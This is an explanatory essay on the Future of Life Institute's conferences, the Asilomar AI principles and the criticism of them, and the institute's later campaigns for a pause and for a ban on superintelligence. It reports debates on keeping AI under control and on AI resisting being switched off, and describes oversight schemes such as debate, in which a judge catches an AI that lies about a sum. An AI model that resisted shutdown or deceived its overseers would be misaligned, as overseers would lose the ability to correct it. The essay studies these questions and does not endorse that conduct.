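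Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It allows such systems and leaves developers to judge what counts as "strict". It may also miss the most likely case, in which a company designs a general-purpose assistant and then uses it to do much of the research on the next model. This creates much the same loop, even though nobody designed the assistant to improve itself.

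Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". That rules out openly selfish projects, but few developers would call their own project selfish. The principle includes no test of whether a developer's claim to serve humanity is sincere, and it leaves open whether a private company may build superintelligence at all. Lin thought it was perhaps the most ambitious of the 23, and expected every group to recommend its own ethics.

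### What 90% agreement shows

The high threshold excluded ideas that a sizeable minority of the guests opposed, but it applied to each principle separately. If a different tenth of the participants rejected each one, nobody may have supported all 23. If a tenth rejected each principle but the objections were independent of each other, only about 9% would have supported the whole list (0.9^23). The real figure was probably much higher, since a few people may have objected to many principles and most of the list was hard to dislike. FLI's account of the process omits the scores for individual principles and the number of people who answered the final survey.

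The method also favoured vague wording. A version of a principle that committed people to less was more likely to reach 90% support, while one that named an enforcer or set a numerical limit gave everyone something to object to. Weld and Yampolskiy show how much people could disagree while supporting the same sentence.

FLI also chose who voted. Members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, might have voted differently on the last five principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in its newsletter at the time that JASON had called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

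Alexander also saw the agreement as valuable because the conference was a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One popular talk, about breaking the taboo on the subject, included the story of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Well-known researchers, many of them publicly sceptical about superintelligence, heard prestigious colleagues call for safety research and get applause. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that this made it common knowledge that everyone valued such work, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

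That seems largely right. A researcher who wants to work on safety needs to know that colleagues will not think less of them for it, and a list of platitudes signed by famous people can provide that assurance. It provides much less guidance to a company deciding whether to train its next model.

### A small group and no enforcement

Blue and Hogan made the fullest case against the principles. In their view, an interconnected group of wealthy people and technology organisations set the terms for a technology they stood to profit from. The public could read the results but had no part in choosing the agenda. They also argued that the principles drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from surveillance, racism and poor working conditions, which researchers had already documented.

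Some of their evidence is wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, at least six times the real number, and name Whittaker among the absent critics, although FLI's caption to the group photograph includes her. They also find an interest in "ways to circumvent regulation" in the programme, but the session on law was about updating legal systems and treaties. Only five of the 23 principles are specifically about the longer term.

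The central complaint still holds after these corrections. Attendance was by invitation, and the other critics Blue and Hogan name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender, are missing from FLI's list. The 23 principles don't mention bias or discrimination. The closest is principle 11, on compatibility with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Under principle 12, people should control the data they generate, but Blue and Hogan noticed that this leaves out data others collect about them.

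Anthony Aguirre of FLI defended the choice of participants to Gizmodo, saying that FLI wanted to involve many kinds of people but also to ground the process in the knowledge of the developers who understood the systems. He considered the vagueness of "beneficial" an advantage at that stage: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as the tools' power. This defence is fair for a first draft but weaker for a text that FLI has never replaced with a more specific one.

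There was also nobody to enforce the principles. Gizmodo pointed out that developers could violate them without consequences, and that FLI had made no provision for updating them. Lin replied that norms can work without legal penalties. He cited the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the US had not joined but, he said, obeyed for fear of global condemnation. The example is weaker now, because the US approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Lin himself did not want to rely on norms alone, and told Conn "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if principles were the main line of defence.

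Other critics wanted the principles to go further. Principles 7 and 8 call for explanations when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that these were much too narrow, because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice, and people can't ask for an explanation of harm they haven't noticed. He wanted developers to be open about what their systems were for and how they worked.

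### Signatures and resolutions

The principles had gathered 5,720 signatures by 2023, about half as many as the 2015 letter, and the total has not changed since. AI and robotics researchers account for 1,797 of the signatures, or 31%, down from about 38% when Gizmodo reported on the early signatories.

In 2018, FLI described the principles as the most widely adopted effort of their kind, with endorsements from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis, Bengio, Musk, Russell and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories. They signed as individuals, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

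California's endorsement was the most official. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018. The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate in August, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018). Lawmakers expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. The Senate vote was unanimous, partly because a resolution of this kind creates no duties for developers.

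In 2023 the Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to 0. The last step recorded in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's referral to a Senate committee that August. Both its text and the official analysis make the principles sound grander than they are. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) describes the 3,923 signatories who were not AI researchers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", but FLI calls them "other endorsers" and lets any visitor to its website submit a signature. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits among the principles' aims, although none of the 23 mentions profits.

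The principles' influence on later codes of AI ethics is harder to measure. Blue and Hogan, citing a 2020 comparison of such codes by Fjeld and colleagues, credit the principles with helping to set the agenda. The principles were early, but FLI had condensed them from existing proposals, so a later code could resemble them because both drew on the same material. FLI kept using the principles and quoted number 20 in its 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models.

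### Principles 5 and 22 in 2026

By late 2026, some forecasters expected principle 22 to matter very soon. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is in effect a forecast of the recursive self-improvement that the principle was meant to control. If they are right, developers will soon have to decide which safety measures count as "strict", a term the principle does not define.

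Companies could slow down more easily if they agreed to do it together, and principle 5 is about that kind of cooperation. The Future of Life Institute reported in August 2026 that over 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for a slowdown option. But if one company slowed down alone, its competitors could catch up or pull ahead, a problem Alexander described in 2017.

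## Beneficial AGI 2019 and the institute's move to public campaigns

By 2019 FLI was no longer one of the few groups working on AI safety. Gronlund welcomed the many new groups working to make AI safe "today and in the near future", and said they were the reason FLI was looking further ahead, to AGI. One such group was the Partnership on AI, which brought together technology companies, universities and civil society. FLI also wanted to discuss what kind of future people should use AGI to create, as well as how to prevent harm.

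The programme had three strands. "Destination" covered the future people should want, technical safety covered how to build machines that do what people intend, and strategy covered politics, including how to avoid a race between companies or countries. At the workshop, small groups worked on destinations and on scenarios for AGI's arrival, and speakers summarised the workshop for the larger conference.

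More than 120 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), but few of the most powerful guests of 2017 returned. Musk, Page, Altman, Hassabis and LeCun are missing from the list. Many researchers and policy staff from DeepMind and OpenAI still attended, including at least a dozen people from DeepMind. The guests also included Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI, who co-founded Anthropic two years later, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who later sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in 2023.

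The guests at Asilomar had noticed how few Chinese and Russian researchers they knew. In 2019, Tiejun Huang, who chaired Peking University's computer science department, sat on the panel about whether to build superintelligence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences debated possible paths to AGI with Bengio, Bostrom and Irina Higgins of DeepMind. Hang Su came from Tsinghua University, and Andrey Ustyuzhanin from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Three guests worked on law and policy at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. One of them, Jason Si, joined a DeepMind strategy researcher on a panel about cooperation between companies and universities.

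### Five disputed questions

FLI surveyed the participants about long-term goals and held panels on the five questions that divided them most. The panels took less than two hours in total. FLI's conference page links to a video of each panel, but has no written summary of the arguments and no slides or recording of the talk summarising the polls, so the size of the disagreements is unknown.

Whether to build superintelligence at all depends partly on what would be lost by waiting. About 58 million people died in 2019. If we assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death, each year of delay would lose about that many lives. Extinction would have killed the 7.7 billion people then alive. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points (58 million ÷ 7.7 billion), even without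 counting future generations. People who think the risk is close to zero will see delay as a waste of lives, while people who put it at 10% and think more research would reduce it will want to wait.

Another panel discussed what should happen to humans, who might stay much as they are, merge with machines or give way to them. The third was about who or what should be in control. If people keep control, only some of them will hold it, and a company or government with an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Giving control to the machine avoids that problem only if its designers have solved value alignment, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

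Selman, Toner and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Japanese company Dwango discussed whether people should prefer AGI to be conscious. If machines remain tools, it is better that they feel nothing, because a conscious tool could suffer and might have a claim not to be switched off. But if machines replace humanity, it is better that they are conscious, because otherwise nobody would be left to enjoy what they built.

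Bostrom, the philosopher Amanda Askell and the psychologist Joshua Greene discussed what goal civilisation should strive for in the last half-hour. Choosing a goal in advance could lock in one generation's moral mistakes, but if nobody chooses, the decision may fall to whoever builds the first superintelligence.

### The technical programme

The technical talks covered quite different approaches. Russell spoke on "provably beneficial AI", which relies on a machine's uncertainty about human preferences, as in the off-switch argument from Asilomar. His student Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a version in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask.

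Other speakers worked on how humans could supervise machines doing work too difficult for people to check. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, then use the trained systems to help people judge harder tasks. Askell, then at OpenAI, spoke on amplification and debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers train a better assistant to imitate the whole process, then repeat it with harder questions.

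In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one of them gives a false total for a million numbers. The judge can't add them all, but can make that system state the sum of each half. If the two sums don't add up to the total, the judge sees the error immediately. If they do, at least one of the two sums must be false, and the rival will point it out. After about 20 rounds of halving, the judge only has to look up a single number. Most important questions don't divide as neatly as a sum, and a judge may be persuaded by a bad argument. Askell was also studying how to find and train good judges.

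Scott Garrabrant of MIRI worked on a more basic problem. The usual mathematics of decision-making treats an agent as if it stood outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, so it is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and other things there can change it. Garrabrant thought researchers needed a theory of such "embedded" agents before they could be confident about aligning one.

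Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent and thought it might instead arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task. A translation service that stops when it finishes its job would gain little from resisting being switched off, so many of the classic worries would apply less to it. The workshop included a debate on whether future AGI systems would optimise a single long-term goal. Rohin Shah, a Berkeley doctoral student who summarised new alignment research in a weekly newsletter, took part and later gave the main conference an overview of the field's research agendas.

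Since then, training on human judgements has gone from a research topic to a standard part of making chatbots, and the systems have become far more capable. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre had pointed out by January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude already wrote and improved its own code.

### No statement and no successor

On the last morning, the participants voted electronically on how to rank action items. FLI's conference page does not include the results, and Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, and CSER (2019) described the meeting without giving them. The conference also does not appear to have produced a joint statement like those of 2015 and 2017. FLI's *Open Letters* page lists nothing from the conference, although it lists a letter on autonomous weapons from health workers two months later.

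The meeting's design probably made a statement less likely. FLI had looked for agreement at Asilomar, but in 2019 it set aside an afternoon for the questions its guests disagreed about most. This was arguably a more honest way to discuss AGI, but it left FLI with less to publish.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held no further conference in the series. The last entry on its *Events work* page is a March 2019 summit at which paying guests imagined life with AI in 2045. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a separate organisation, now holds an annual meeting for academics, policymakers, campaigners and companies. FLI's next big gathering, in 2026, was for a very different group of people.

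### The pause letter and the call for a ban

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins by quoting Asilomar principle 20, that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says this was not happening. FLI wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. FLI, which had invited several technology leaders to Asilomar six years earlier, also wrote that decisions about humanity's future should not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

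The letter has 31,810 signatures. Musk, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn signed, but LeCun refused because he disagreed with its premise. Yudkowsky, who had been in San Juan in 2015, refused because he thought its demands were too modest. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper on the dangers of large language models the letter cites, objected that it drew attention away from harm AI was already causing. Blue and Hogan later made the same complaint about Asilomar.

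No leading laboratory stopped, and The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The letter did not bind its signatories, and Musk, who had signed it, founded a new AI company, xAI, that year.

In October 2025, FLI asked for much more in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, were among the first to sign. Other early signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who had attended the 2019 conference. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the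 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI's website now lists 134,015 signatures. The statement's own page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, but that count is probably older.

### New Orleans, 2026

FLI's conference in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026 brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included trade unionists, church leaders, conservative academics and parents whose children had been harmed online. Aguirre, Grace, the researcher David Krueger and two leaders of MIRI were among the few who had also attended the 2019 conference. The attendee list published with FLI's draft, *The Pro-Human AI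 Declaration* (2026), includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition wrote the resulting declaration's 33 principles at several workshops and finalised them after New Orleans. The declaration answers most of the questions that FLI treated as open in 2019.

| Question in 2019 | Answer in the 2026 declaration |
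| --- | --- |
| Should we build superintelligence? | Not before scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
| What should happen to humans? | AI should serve them, not replace them |
| Who or what should be in control? | Humans, and this is "non-negotiable" |
| Should AGI be conscious? | Developers should not design AI that would deserve personhood |
| What should civilisation strive for? | No single goal, but AI must not severely limit humanity's future options |

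The declaration takes some of its wording almost unchanged from Asilomar, including the statement that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Elsewhere it is much stricter. Asilomar principle 22 allowed self-improving systems under strict controls, whereas the declaration rules out designing AI that can improve itself autonomously. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The published text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organisations, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was in San Juan in 2015. Hardin also lists Russell and Meredith Whittaker, who were both at Asilomar.

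### Insiders or the public

The case for working with insiders is that they decide what gets built and understand it best. A researcher can change a training method without waiting for a law, and rivals who know each other may find it easier to agree on safety standards. Outside pressure could also make companies more defensive and less willing to discuss their problems. However, the insiders who met at FLI's conferences still went on to compete with each other. Safety research became respectable among them, but an agreement to slow down would have required far more from each company than signing a letter did.

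Only governments can impose that cost on every company at once, and they are more likely to do it if voters care. FLI has accordingly budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign in five US states, more than the roughly $7 million it announced for all 37 research projects in 2015. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll is weak evidence that voters would accept the economic costs of a ban or vote for a politician who promised one, because FLI organised the declaration and few people would oppose proof of safety when asked in those terms.

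The Statement on Superintelligence, like the Asilomar Principles, also leaves out the terms that a broad coalition would find hard to agree on. It doesn't specify how a regulator would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, or how many scientists make a consensus. Still, public pressure suits FLI's present aim better, because researchers could support safety work in 2015 with almost no harm to their employers' business, while a ban on superintelligence would end what several of those companies now regard as their main project.

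By September 2026, heads of state had taken up the subject. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling the most advanced models. The response, *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.
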